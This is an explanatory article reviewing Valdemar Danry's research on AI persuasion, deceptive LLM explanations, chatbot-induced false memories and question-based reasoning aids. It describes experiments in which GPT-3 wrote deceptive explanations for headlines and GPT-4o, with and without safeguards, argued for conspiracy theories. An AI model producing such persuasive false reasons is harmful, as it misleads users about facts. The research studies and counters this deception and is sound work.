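# Valdemar Danry on AI persuasion, deceptive explanations and the effects of chatbots on users

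## Who is Valdemar Danry, and what does he think AI should do for human reasoning?

Valdemar Danry is a PhD researcher at the MIT Media Lab who studies how artificial intelligence changes the way people reason. He works in the Fluid Interfaces group, led by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. In his field, human-computer interaction, he builds chat interfaces and wearable devices and runs experiments on the people who use them. Much of his recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can generate arguments for a claim as well as the claim itself.

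A biography from the arts organisation Kontejner, *Valdemar Danry*, gives his background as philosophy of mind, neuroscience, AI and extended reality (the family of technologies that includes virtual reality), and describes him as an artist as well as a researcher. The publication list on the MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry* page includes a 2020 wearable that gave its user feedback on arguments, a 2022 paper on people's sense of self when they integrate with computers, and a 2024 device that stimulates the retina electrically to give its wearer more spatial awareness. By the time of his master's thesis, reasoning had become his main subject. Danry (2023), in *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, studied software that checks logic, people's susceptibility to deceptive AI explanations, and a way of having the AI ask questions instead of giving answers.

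Danry did almost all of this work with others. His thesis adviser, Maes, co-wrote most of the papers, as did Pat Pataranutaporn, whom the MIT Media Lab's *Theme* page on "AI co-reasoners" now lists as an assistant professor. Ziv Epstein and Matthew Groh worked with him on deceptive explanations, Yaoli Mao on the question-asking system, and Joanne Leong and Misha Sra on AI-generated characters. Danry has also collaborated with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a trial of how chatbot use affects people.

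### The case against an answer machine

Danry's official profile, the MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry*, gives his aim as finding out how AI can "amplify rather than erode human reasoning". He argues for this aim in his talks and papers, starting from a fairly low opinion of how people reason unaided. In his thesis abstract, he writes that people still struggle with bias, emotion and the limits of their rationality, in a world with too much information. On this view, people need help with reasoning, and the question is what kind of help leaves them better off.

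Danry thinks passivity is one thing that erodes reasoning. In the abstract for a March 2026 talk in the MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series* (2026), he warns that AI systems are subtly taking over people's thinking and, "left unchecked", could make them dependent and less able to reason for themselves. The closest research term is *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement would have been better. For example, a nurse who correctly remembers a dose but changes the chart to match a chatbot's wrong answer is overreliant. If the chatbot had been right and the nurse wrong, deferring would have been sensible, so the fault lies in failing to tell the two situations apart.

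The other danger is a bad reason that sounds like a good one. Computer scientists have long hoped to cure overreliance with *explainable AI*, meaning methods that let people understand why a system gave an output. A bank's software turns down a loan, for instance, and shows that the applicant's existing debts weighed most; the applicant can then check the debts. A language model can produce something that looks much the same. Ask it to finish the sentence "This headline is false because" and it will supply a reason, whether or not the headline is false and whether or not the reason played any part in how the model reached its verdict. In an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, such made-up reasons misled people further than a bare wrong label did. (Maes contributed equally to the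 paper; an error at submission left her off the author list.)

These two worries don't have equal support. The experiment measured how far people changed their ratings of headlines in a single sitting, and the paper's stated limitations include its focus on short-term effects. People who rely on AI for years may lose the ability to reason, but that is a much larger claim, and an experiment of this kind can't establish it.

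In April 2025, Danry and eight co-organisers proposed an alternative at a workshop in Yokohama, held at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction. *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes "AI-augmented reasoning systems" as cognitive assistants whose feedback helps users improve their critical reasoning. Such a system might point out a flaw in an argument, suggest a counter-argument or supply evidence. For example, a reader might see a claim that a new mayor must have caused a rise in crime because it came after the mayor took office. An answer machine would reply that the claim is unsupported, while an augmented-reasoning system might ask what else changed that year, so that the reader could find the flaw themselves. MIT Media Lab's project page on this questioning method, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve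 Critical Thinking*, calls the AI in this role a "critical thinking stimulator rather than an information teller".

Part of Danry's case for preferring this to a machine that is simply right concerns what to measure. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Theme* page, what ultimately matters is how the human and the AI perform together, and whether their joint decisions are accurate, fair and supportive of human agency. The AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine how well they do together. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts every answer is also right nine times in ten, one who catches its errors does better, and one who rejects its correct answers does worse.

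On the website for the MIT Media Lab's workshop *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning* (2025), the organisers say that AI systems should engage users in reflective thinking or build "strong, appropriate intuitions", and they ask for designs that put autonomy and long-term learning first. They want people to make better-informed decisions and to "feel that they arrived at" those decisions by thinking for themselves.

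The argument from joint performance holds only while the person has something to add. Once a system is so much better than its user that most of the user's corrections make things worse, the team does best when the human defers. Danry and his co-authors grant in the deceptive-explanations paper that newer models invent fewer falsehoods. As that continues, his case has to rest more and more on learning and autonomy, which are worth caring about, but pursuing them will sometimes reduce accuracy. Most people are happy to give up long division, but fewer would be happy to give up deciding how to vote. Danry's position is most persuasive for decisions like voting, where it matters that the conclusion belongs to the person who acts on it.

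The word "feel" in the workshop's definition is a bigger problem, because a skilled manipulator also leaves people feeling that they reached a conclusion by themselves, for example by asking leading questions. Danry and his co-authors write in the deceptive-explanations paper that an AI that asks questions could tie a deceptive system more closely to the user's thinking and make the deception harder to spot. So the feeling can't be the test, and a better one is whether people reason better about new problems after they stop using the system.

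That test also separates Danry's goal from the related one of correcting false beliefs. The workshop's opening speaker, the psychologist Thomas Costello, developed DebunkBot, a public AI tool for combatting conspiracy theories. DebunkBot succeeds if a conversation with it leaves someone with one fewer false belief. By Danry's standard, that person would also need to see through the next conspiracy theory without help.

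### From reflection to intuition

Danry's most recent argument is partly a criticism of his own approach. Asking people questions, or making them justify an answer before they see the AI's, gets them to slow down. In *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes (2026) accept that this works, but they think it isn't enough on its own. Reflection takes effort, interrupts what people are doing, and depends on their being willing. Most judgements come from intuition, which they define as a fast appraisal that arrives with a feeling of confidence or conflict before any deliberate thought. Prompts to reflect may improve one decision without changing those fast appraisals.

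They therefore want AI to train intuition as well. Experienced radiologists spot abnormalities in a fraction of a second, and firefighters recognise a type of situation and act without comparing options. There is also evidence that practice with logical structures and fallacies makes people better at noticing flawed arguments later. Danry and Maes sort the possible techniques into five kinds, which run from constant prompting to long-term training:

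- always-on reflection, such as requiring an answer from the user before the AI shows its own;
- selective reflection, which interrupts only when an error looks likely;
- cued intuition, which changes what stands out, for example by hiding the names on job applications;
- shaping intuitions, as when a label reveals a persuasive line to be a personal attack;
- creating new intuitions through repeated practice with feedback.

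To choose among these, a system would need detailed information about its user. Danry and Maes propose measuring gaze, facial expression and skin conductance, and building "cognitive maps" of a person's reasoning habits from data such as their writing, searches and email.

This position paper draws on other people's findings and tests no system of its own, and everyday reasoning differs greatly from radiology. Radiology trainees can be shown many scans and told which ones contained a tumour, but people reading political news seldom find out the same day which headlines were false. The feedback would have to come from the system, so whoever designs the system would decide what feels wrong to its users. Danry and Maes list manipulation, covert persuasion and surveillance among the risks, and they ask for transparency, user control and designs that build independent competence. Still, the proposal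 is in tension with the earlier ideal, because it's much harder to argue with a gut feeling that somebody else has trained than with a question.

### Who should prevent the deception

In the deceptive-explanations paper, Danry and colleagues suggest helping users resist misleading AI explanations through tutorials on logical fallacies, prompts to reflect, enforced waiting times and displays of alternative viewpoints. But they write that the companies that make language models "might hold some if not all of the responsibility" for what they release, because they are best placed to build in safeguards. They add that governments could require mechanisms against deception before release and make developers liable if the mechanisms fail. They compare these mechanisms to the built-in features that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

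Training in logic helps people notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. But some deceptive explanations are logically valid, meaning that they would establish the conclusion if they were true. An example is "Vaccine factories emit more carbon than all other industry combined, so vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis." The premise is false, but only someone who knows about emissions will notice. Nobody can know enough about every subject, so it makes sense to address deceptive explanations where they are produced.

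False explanations are harder for a machine to detect than banknotes, which weakens the comparison. Banknotes have a fixed design, and many carry patterns meant to let machines recognise them, but false explanations have no such mark. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot defends the vaccine claim by citing two processes that manufacturers really use, but draws a false conclusion from them. Checking explanations also takes a lot of work. For the experiment, a professional fact-checker instructed the authors, who each verified the explanations independently and broke them down into premises and inferences, then discussed their disagreements. They ended up with 56 explanations for 28 headlines. A chatbot company would need to do this for millions of answers a day, some about events that no one has yet reported properly.

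Another difference is that hardly anyone has an honest need for a perfect copy of a banknote, whereas many people, including debaters, novelists and teachers of critical thinking, have honest reasons to ask for a good argument for a false claim. Danry's team had the model GPT-3 complete "This is TRUE because" for false headlines, and a strict block would have stopped their study. A copier's block also protects other people from the user, while a chatbot's user is often the one deceived, sometimes by an unintended malfunction. And a determined propagandist can modify a freely available model, and its original maker can't prevent this. The paper describes someone who retrained one on posts from an offensive online forum and generated more than 30,000 new ones.

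Developers can still have a narrower duty than "prevent deception", which is to make it harder. Copier safeguards are worth having for the same reason, though they don't end counterfeiting. Before release, a developer could measure how often a model invents support for false claims, reduce that rate, and train the model to refuse the most obvious requests for disinformation. The paper cites evidence that some models produce misinformation more readily than others, which suggests that developers' choices make a difference. A court could hold a company liable for skipping this work far more easily than for each false sentence. Danry and colleagues don't say how effective a safeguard must be for a developer to escape liability, which is the main question for language models, though not for copiers.

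### How to read the experiments

Danry's claims about what AI does to people rest largely on *randomised experiments*, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. For example, 200 volunteers might rate a false headline, with software assigning each person at random to see the AI's label either with an explanation or alone. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, education, trust in AI and everything else. If the group that saw the explanation believes the headline more, by a margin too large to put down to luck, the explanation is the likely cause. Comparing people who *chose* to read explanations with people who didn't would not show this, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

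*Preregistration* means publishing the planned analysis before seeing the data. A team that measures ten outcomes and reports only the one that came out well can make noise look like a discovery, and a public plan makes that hard to hide. Danry and colleagues preregistered their analysis of deceptive explanations, but they mark the comparison in the paper's title, between deceptive and honest explanations, as "not preregistered". That result may still be right, but it deserves less weight than one the team had committed to testing.

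Researchers usually report the size of an effect as a *regression coefficient*, written β, which is the estimated change in an outcome associated with a given change in one factor when the other factors in the analysis are held fixed. Suppose people rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and adding an explanation has a β of 0.3. This means people who saw the explanation rated the headline 0.3 points higher, on average, than comparable people who didn't. If the factor is a quantity, such as minutes of chatbot use, β is the change per unit, so 0.01 per minute amounts to 0.6 for an hour. Coefficients in different units can't be compared directly. A β from a randomised study also doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. Participants were randomly assigned to see an explanation, but their knowledge of the topic was not assigned, so a coefficient for self-rated knowledge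 shows only that it was associated with the outcome.

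## Can AI explanations and chatbots make people believe or remember false things?

AI explanations and chatbots can make people believe or remember false things, at least for the length of an experiment. Danry's evidence is about belief, and most of it comes from one large study of news headlines that he and his co-authors have published in several versions. His colleagues did the work on memory. It is harder to say how much a false explanation adds to the effect of a false verdict, or whether false explanations persuade better than honest ones, because both answers depend on calculations that the abstracts leave out.

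### The headline experiment

Danry and colleagues showed GPT-3 a dozen samples from a public collection of fact-checks, then had it write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They kept the explanations that were closest to the headline and least repetitive, checked them, and discarded more until 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants therefore saw GPT-3's best output, which a propagandist might also take the time to select.

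Each participant rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Participants were randomly assigned to see either labels alone ("This is FALSE") or labels with reasons. In both groups the AI was honest about half the time and deceptive the rest, and the researchers told participants this only at the end. For example, one true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest explanation was that he had been in Poland in March, and the deceptive one was that he had visited troops in Germany but never in Poland.

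The 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference paper describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, covers 1,192 people. About half rated headlines, and the others rated trivia, such as whether Monaco is the world's smallest country. (The two groups it lists, 589 and 610, add up to 1,199.) The conference paper covers only the 589 who rated headlines.

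### What the coefficients compare

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive labels raised belief in false headlines (β = 0.71) and lowered belief in true ones (β = −1.72). They also report that explanations strengthened both effects (β = 0.32 and −0.72). Only the 0.71 can be read directly as a change in belief. The other three coefficients are *interaction terms*, which measure how much one factor's effect depends on another.

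The regression starts from a false headline with an honest label, which people rated 1.68 on average. Making the label deceptive adds 0.71. The −1.72 is the *difference* between what a deceptive label does to a true headline and what it does to a false one. The actual drop for true headlines is therefore 0.71 − 1.72, or about one point. Adding up the terms in the same way gives the average final rating for every combination:

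| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Adding a false explanation to a wrong label moved people about a quarter of a point further from the truth than the wrong label alone, for both true and false headlines. That is much less than one would expect from the −0.72 figure, and most of the shift came from the label. The published significance tests examine whether explanations widen the gap between honest and deceptive feedback, so they don't directly test the quarter-point difference. Part of the widening comes from honest explanations, which helped slightly.

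With deceptive labels, people on average still rated true headlines a little above false ones, but the quarter-point difference was enough that with deceptive explanations they rated the false headlines higher.

Explanations have so far had a detectable extra effect only for headlines, not for trivia, although bare deceptive labels swayed people more on trivia. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because it matters less to them. Lack of knowledge could also explain the difference, since participants said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Someone who doesn't know how many elevators the Empire State Building has will probably believe the label.

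The preprint also contains an error in its sample trivia item, which treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and presents the explanation that the box is matte black as honest. Flight recorders are orange, and the full list of statements at the back marks the item false. The main results don't depend on this error.

### Who was easier to mislead

The researchers gave participants three questions from the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People who do well on the test are usually better at spotting fake news, but here their scores made no detectable difference to how much deceptive feedback influenced them. Three questions measure reflection only coarsely, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

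Deceptive labels did have more effect on people who trusted AI more. Each additional standard deviation of trust increased a deceptive label's effect on belief in false headlines by 0.35 points, according to the regression table. (The text gives 0.38, which is the trivia figure.) Explanations didn't detectably add to this. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have trusted the AI because it had already convinced them.

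Danry and colleagues write that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be *more* susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines (β = 0.18). This is another interaction term, and the combined estimates support a weaker claim. When the AI gave only a deceptive label, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge was associated with 0.16 points less belief in a false headline. When it added a deceptive explanation, the figure was 0.05 points less. So knowledge seems to have lost most of its protective value without making people more likely to believe the headlines. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, and a fluent false explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

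### Would lessons in logic help?

Half of the deceptive explanations were logically valid. For example, one explanation disputed a true headline that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand, claiming that Newsmax had no such plans and was cutting costs. If that claim were true, the headline would be false. An invalid explanation supported the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. It cited honours for his research on HIV, which he could have received without winning any Nobel.

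Invalid deceptive explanations were less convincing than valid ones on false headlines (β = −0.35), with a difference in belief of about 0.23 points after adding the other relevant term. There was no detectable difference on true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot invalid arguments could make them more resilient.

That may be right, but the experiment gives it little support. Nobody received any training, and the invalid explanations weren't randomly assigned to headlines, because each headline had just one deceptive explanation. Of the 11 false headlines, four had a valid explanation and seven had an invalid one. Those with invalid explanations include "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", and those with valid ones include a story about Elon Musk offering to buy and then delete Facebook. People may have doubted the Cheney story because it was absurd rather than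 because its explanation was invalid.

The researchers' sorting of explanations as valid or invalid is also debatable. For the headline "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine", they counted as valid an explanation that said bombs had hit a road near a village where Biden had a villa, even though this doesn't show that the villa itself was bombed. Separately, the regression table includes all 11,780 ratings, even those from people who never saw an explanation, though the text describes an analysis that excludes them.

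Another, somewhat more encouraging analysis in the preprint used GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its label. For false headlines, higher estimates went with larger shifts in belief. This fits the idea that people respond to apparent logical support, though the ratings are a model's estimates rather than people's own judgments.

Logic alone can't distinguish honest explanations from deceptive ones, because either kind can be logically valid or invalid. The researchers coded 14 of the 28 deceptive explanations and 14 of the 28 honest ones as invalid, so a person who rejected every invalid explanation would have rejected as many honest ones as deceptive ones. The researchers balanced the set on purpose, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Danry and colleagues also propose AI-framed questioning as a remedy, but this experiment didn't test it.

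### Are false reasons more convincing than honest ones?

The title of the 2025 paper says that deceptive AI explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, and MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), repeats the claim. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones on true headlines, and by 0.29 more on false headlines. This comparison was not preregistered. It also uses the *absolute* change in rating, so a participant who distrusted the AI and moved the other way would count as persuaded.

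A bigger problem is that people didn't start in the middle of the scale. Ratings of false headlines ended at 1.61 after honest explanations and 2.64 after deceptive ones, with average changes of 0.39 and 0.68. If most people moved in the AI's direction, they started near 2 in both cases (1.61 + 0.39 = 2.00 and 2.64 − 0.68 = 1.96). Someone who starts at 2 can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points towards "definitely true". People were already mostly right, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

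The result for false headlines reverses when the change in ratings is measured as a share of the distance from the average first rating to the end of the scale. Honest explanations moved people about 39% of that distance, and deceptive ones about 23%. For true headlines, where the average first rating was around 3.25, the figures are roughly 31% for honest explanations and 42% for deceptive ones. These are estimates from averages, and individual ratings would give a better answer. The published analysis doesn't make this correction. Its only predictor is whether the feedback was honest or deceptive, so it doesn't control for the first rating.

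Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) gave their paper on an earlier, smaller experiment a more cautious title, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest AI systems*. In the experiment, 128 people judged 14 headlines. Before any AI feedback, their accuracy was 62.7% on false headlines and 53.1% on true ones. Honest explanations raised these figures to 79.3% and 83.9%, while deceptive ones lowered them to 25.8% and 41.7%. Averaged over both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount.

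The 2024 preprint on the larger experiment added the stronger claim that deceptive explanations are "more convincing than honest" ones. When the team released the data from that experiment in July 2023, the abstract of *AI systems that generate deceptive explanations can amplify beliefs in false information* compared deceptive explanations with deceptive labels and did not mention honest explanations being weaker.

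GPT-3's honest explanations were sometimes weak. Its honest argument against the claim that Fauci had won a Nobel Prize was that Barack Obama had won the prize in 2009. A competent fact-checker could have done better, so even if the deceptive explanations had clearly been more convincing, they would only have outperformed GPT-3's honest ones. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds were about equally convincing.

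### Newer models, in conversation

A better test would start with people who are undecided, so that they can move equally far either way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first of four studies, with 1,092 people, average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the ordinary version complied just as readily and produced similar results.

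When people have room to move in both directions, chatbots shift their beliefs toward falsehood about as much as toward truth, on average. Large shifts were more common in the debunking group, where 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the conspiracy. Danry and colleagues had guessed that deceptive explanations persuade because they seem novel. Costello's participants did report learning more new information from the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

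The false beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least straight away. When a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, belief fell to about six points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped prevent false beliefs. When it promoted conspiracies, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than without the instruction. It debunked conspiracies about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. These results support Danry's view that developers can do something about deception, although an instruction to be accurate won't stop someone who controls the model's instructions.

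AI can now be more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the AI shifted views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

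The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In the headline study, GPT-3's explanations were a sentence or two long, and readers couldn't object and get an answer. A current chatbot can give far more reasons and tailor them to the reader's objection, so the quarter-point effect probably understates what is now possible. But policy preferences, unlike headlines, have no correct answer, and persuading someone to favour a tax isn't deceiving them.

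The AI's lead over people was larger among participants who were initially fairly unsympathetic to the policy (8.7 points) than among those who were initially fairly sympathetic (3.7 points). Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agree have less room to change, and the headline study has the same difficulty.

### False memories

A *false memory* is a recollection of something that didn't happen, or happened differently. It can be more troublesome than a false belief because the person treats it as first-hand evidence. Someone who doubts a headline can look it up, but a witness to a robbery may have only their memory to rely on.

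The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question can alter a memory. She and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none.

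Loftus has since worked with the MIT Media Lab on whether chatbots can also create false memories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), by Samantha Chan, Pataranutaporn, Aditya Suri, Wazeer Zulfikar, Maes and Loftus, found that a chatbot built on a language model increased false memories when it conducted the interviews. Danry was not an author, but the study is easily mistaken for his because Pataranutaporn and Maes are his regular co-authors and the two teams cite each other's work.

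The finding is relevant to Danry's ideas because it concerns questions. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues cite it as a warning that misleading questions from an AI could create false memories. A question such as "What colour was the gun?" implies that there was a gun, and a witness who is busy recalling the colour may not dispute it. The corrections that worked on conspiracy beliefs might not work here, because they relied on public facts, which can't settle what one person saw.

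## Can AI be designed to make people reason better?

Danry and his co-authors have built AI systems that help people judge arguments and headlines during use. The one study that followed people for several weeks found no lasting improvement when they judged without the AI.

### A voice that checks for evidence

In *Wearable Reasoner*, Danry (2020) presented prototype glasses he had built with colleagues that tell the wearer whether an argument comes with evidence. Nick Bild explains how they work in *Trust Me, I’m an AI*, an article on the electronics site Hackster. A microphone in the frame picks up speech, and a linked phone turns it into text. Software adds punctuation, and a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) decides whether the speaker has backed up the claim. The wearer hears the result through speakers in the frame. The classifier was trained on an IBM dataset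 of claims and evidence on 58 divisive topics, and it was right 90.5% of the time on average.

Suppose a colleague says that schools should require uniforms because a survey found less bullying in schools that did. In its basic mode, the device reports only that the claim is supported. In its explaining mode, it also gives a sample of the evidence, in this case the survey.

In the user study, participants heard arguments on divisive issues and rated how far they agreed, how reasonable each argument was, and how willing they were to donate to an organisation that backed the claim. With the explaining version, people found claims with evidence more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. According to the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner*, users also liked having a second opinion. Neither the page nor the paper's abstract gives a result for donations. They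 also give no separate result for the basic version, so they don't show how much the explanation added.

Preferring claims that come with evidence is sensible, but the device checks only whether the speaker offers some, so a made-up survey would count as much as a real one. The explaining mode may also have raised agreement partly by repeating the speaker's case, since people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it again. MIT Media Lab expected explanations to prevent overreliance, but in Danry's later experiment with headlines, false explanations misled people slightly more than false labels alone.

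### Turning the explanation into a question

One way round this is for the AI to analyse the argument but hold back its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, call this *AI-framed questioning*: the AI turns the relevant information into a question and leaves the user to answer it. They had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. (The project page says 210.)

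A screenshot in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, shows one of the flawed arguments. It claims that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, and gives as its reason that Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The study compared three kinds of feedback, which for this argument would look roughly like this:

- With no feedback, the reader has only the argument.
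- With a causal explanation, the AI gives a verdict and a reason, such as "This is invalid because one failed bill doesn't show that every government action would fail."
- With an AI-framed question, the AI asks whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions couldn't succeed.

People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no feedback. The abstract gives no percentages, but a short business summary, Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!*, gives figures for an argument about violent video games. In that example, 70% of participants spotted the flaw when the AI asked a question, compared with about half when they saw a statement. It is unclear whether that half had also seen an explanation, so the figures are only a rough guide. According to MIT Media Lab, questions also left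 people wanting to check more sources before making up their minds.

The proposed mechanism is that a question makes people think. A reader can accept or dismiss an explanation without following it, but to answer the question about the Equality Bill, they have to compare one bill with everything a government might do, and the comparison exposes the flaw.

The explanations in this study came from a system that was always correct. Anyone who accepted all of them would have had a perfect score, so explanations can only have done worse than questions because people ignored or rejected some of them. This counts in favour of questions, especially on divisive topics, where people may dislike being told that an argument they agree with is bad. But the study couldn't test whether questions reduce overreliance, because the AI made no mistakes for people to accept.

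The questions also hinted at the answer. "Does it follow that...?" strongly suggests "no", and the rest of the sentence points to the gap in the argument. Some participants may have thought the matter through while others took the hint, and a single session with the AI's feedback on screen can't distinguish between the two. The abstract also reports the improvement only for flawed arguments. Someone who had become suspicious of every argument would catch more of the flawed ones, but would also reject more good ones.

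Even a good question about logic can leave a false premise unchallenged. The 2010 Equality Bill became the Equality Act, which Parliament has amended but never repealed. A participant could answer the AI's question correctly and still be misinformed about British law.

A dishonest system could use the same technique to make a sound argument look weak. Suppose every patient on a ward has had a vaccine, and Ana is a patient there. Ana must have had the vaccine, but an AI could ask, "Can you really judge one person by the group she belongs to?" This question is misleading but sounds like a lesson in critical thinking, so Danry and colleagues' later warning about misleading questions applies to their own method.

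### Where questions fall short

Independent experiments suggest that questions work less well when people lack the facts. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, gave 98 people 40 factual claims to judge. For each claim, participants gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. Socratic questions, which probed for missing evidence, led people to change to the correct answer at a rate of 6.7%, against an average of 33.1%. Accuracy rose most when the advice explained the reasoning step by step or stated the key evidence.

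This is consistent with the 2023 result because the tasks differ. The argument about the Equality Bill contains everything a reader needs to find its logical flaw. But one of Sabouri and colleagues' example claims is that the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, and someone who has never seen it can't work out by reflection that it is set in New York. Most political misinformation combines flawed reasoning with false claims that people may lack the knowledge to correct, so an assistant that only asks questions will often leave them stuck. The size of the gap is uncertain because each style was used for only five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style. The Socratic questions may have been paired with claims on which people's minds were harder to change. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

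Explanations may also be safer when they show their evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the AI picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they related to its verdict. People who saw these explanations didn't rely on wrong advice any more than people who saw no explanation. By contrast, the GPT-3 explanations in Danry's headline study mostly made factual claims without showing where they came from. *Show me the evidence* warns that cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive, but its result is a reason not to give up on explanations altogether.

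The other difficulty is effort, which Danry and Maes also raise. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment on food choices in which limiting people's access to the AI's recommendations reduced overreliance, but participants found the task more demanding.

People can also justify a decision without thinking much about it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to write a justification for accepting or rejecting flawed AI suggestions about their writing. When they accepted one, the most common kind of justification was a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable". Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". They decided correctly, but there is little sign that the exercise made them think. A chatbot could prompt more thought than a blank text box by responding to what people write. In *Critical Inker* (2026), a pilot study, four writers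 discussed their essays with a Socratic chatbot, and one said that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". One complaint was that it asked about something the essay went on to answer. With only three writers in the comparison group, the pilot is too small to show whether the essays or the reasoning improved.

### A month with a persuasive chatbot

None of these results shows whether people reason better once they no longer have the AI. Anku Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, which appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026. Rani and Danry contributed equally to the paper. The team recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain and analysed the 67 who passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart.

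In each session, participants first judged on their own whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, in up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer.

The persuasion raised accuracy on the discussed items by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

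However, on the new items that people judged alone after the chat, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. According to the paper's abstract, AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". This claim is stronger than the data support, because people made these judgements at the end of a 40-minute session, right after the chatbot had been doing much of the work. Their judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because they had not used the AI for two weeks. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the true change could have been zero.

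The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness might explain the sharper drop at the end of sessions. The news items could also be responsible, because the analysis adjusts for differences between participants but not between items. Almost all of the decline came from fake news, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news barely changed. If tired participants had been guessing, they would probably have done worse on real news too. Participants may have become less suspicious, but the fakes in the last session may also have been harder to spot.

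The finding in the paper's title, that the dialogues built no lasting skill, is better supported. If people had learned much from the first two sessions, they should have started the third noticeably better than they started the first, but the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of less than two points. The study had no comparison group, so people might have got worse without the AI. But it doesn't support the hope that people pick up good judgement just by talking to an AI that has it. A more accurate chatbot probably wouldn't have changed this, since the researchers had already removed the six items that theirs got wrong.

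### Could a questioning chatbot teach more?

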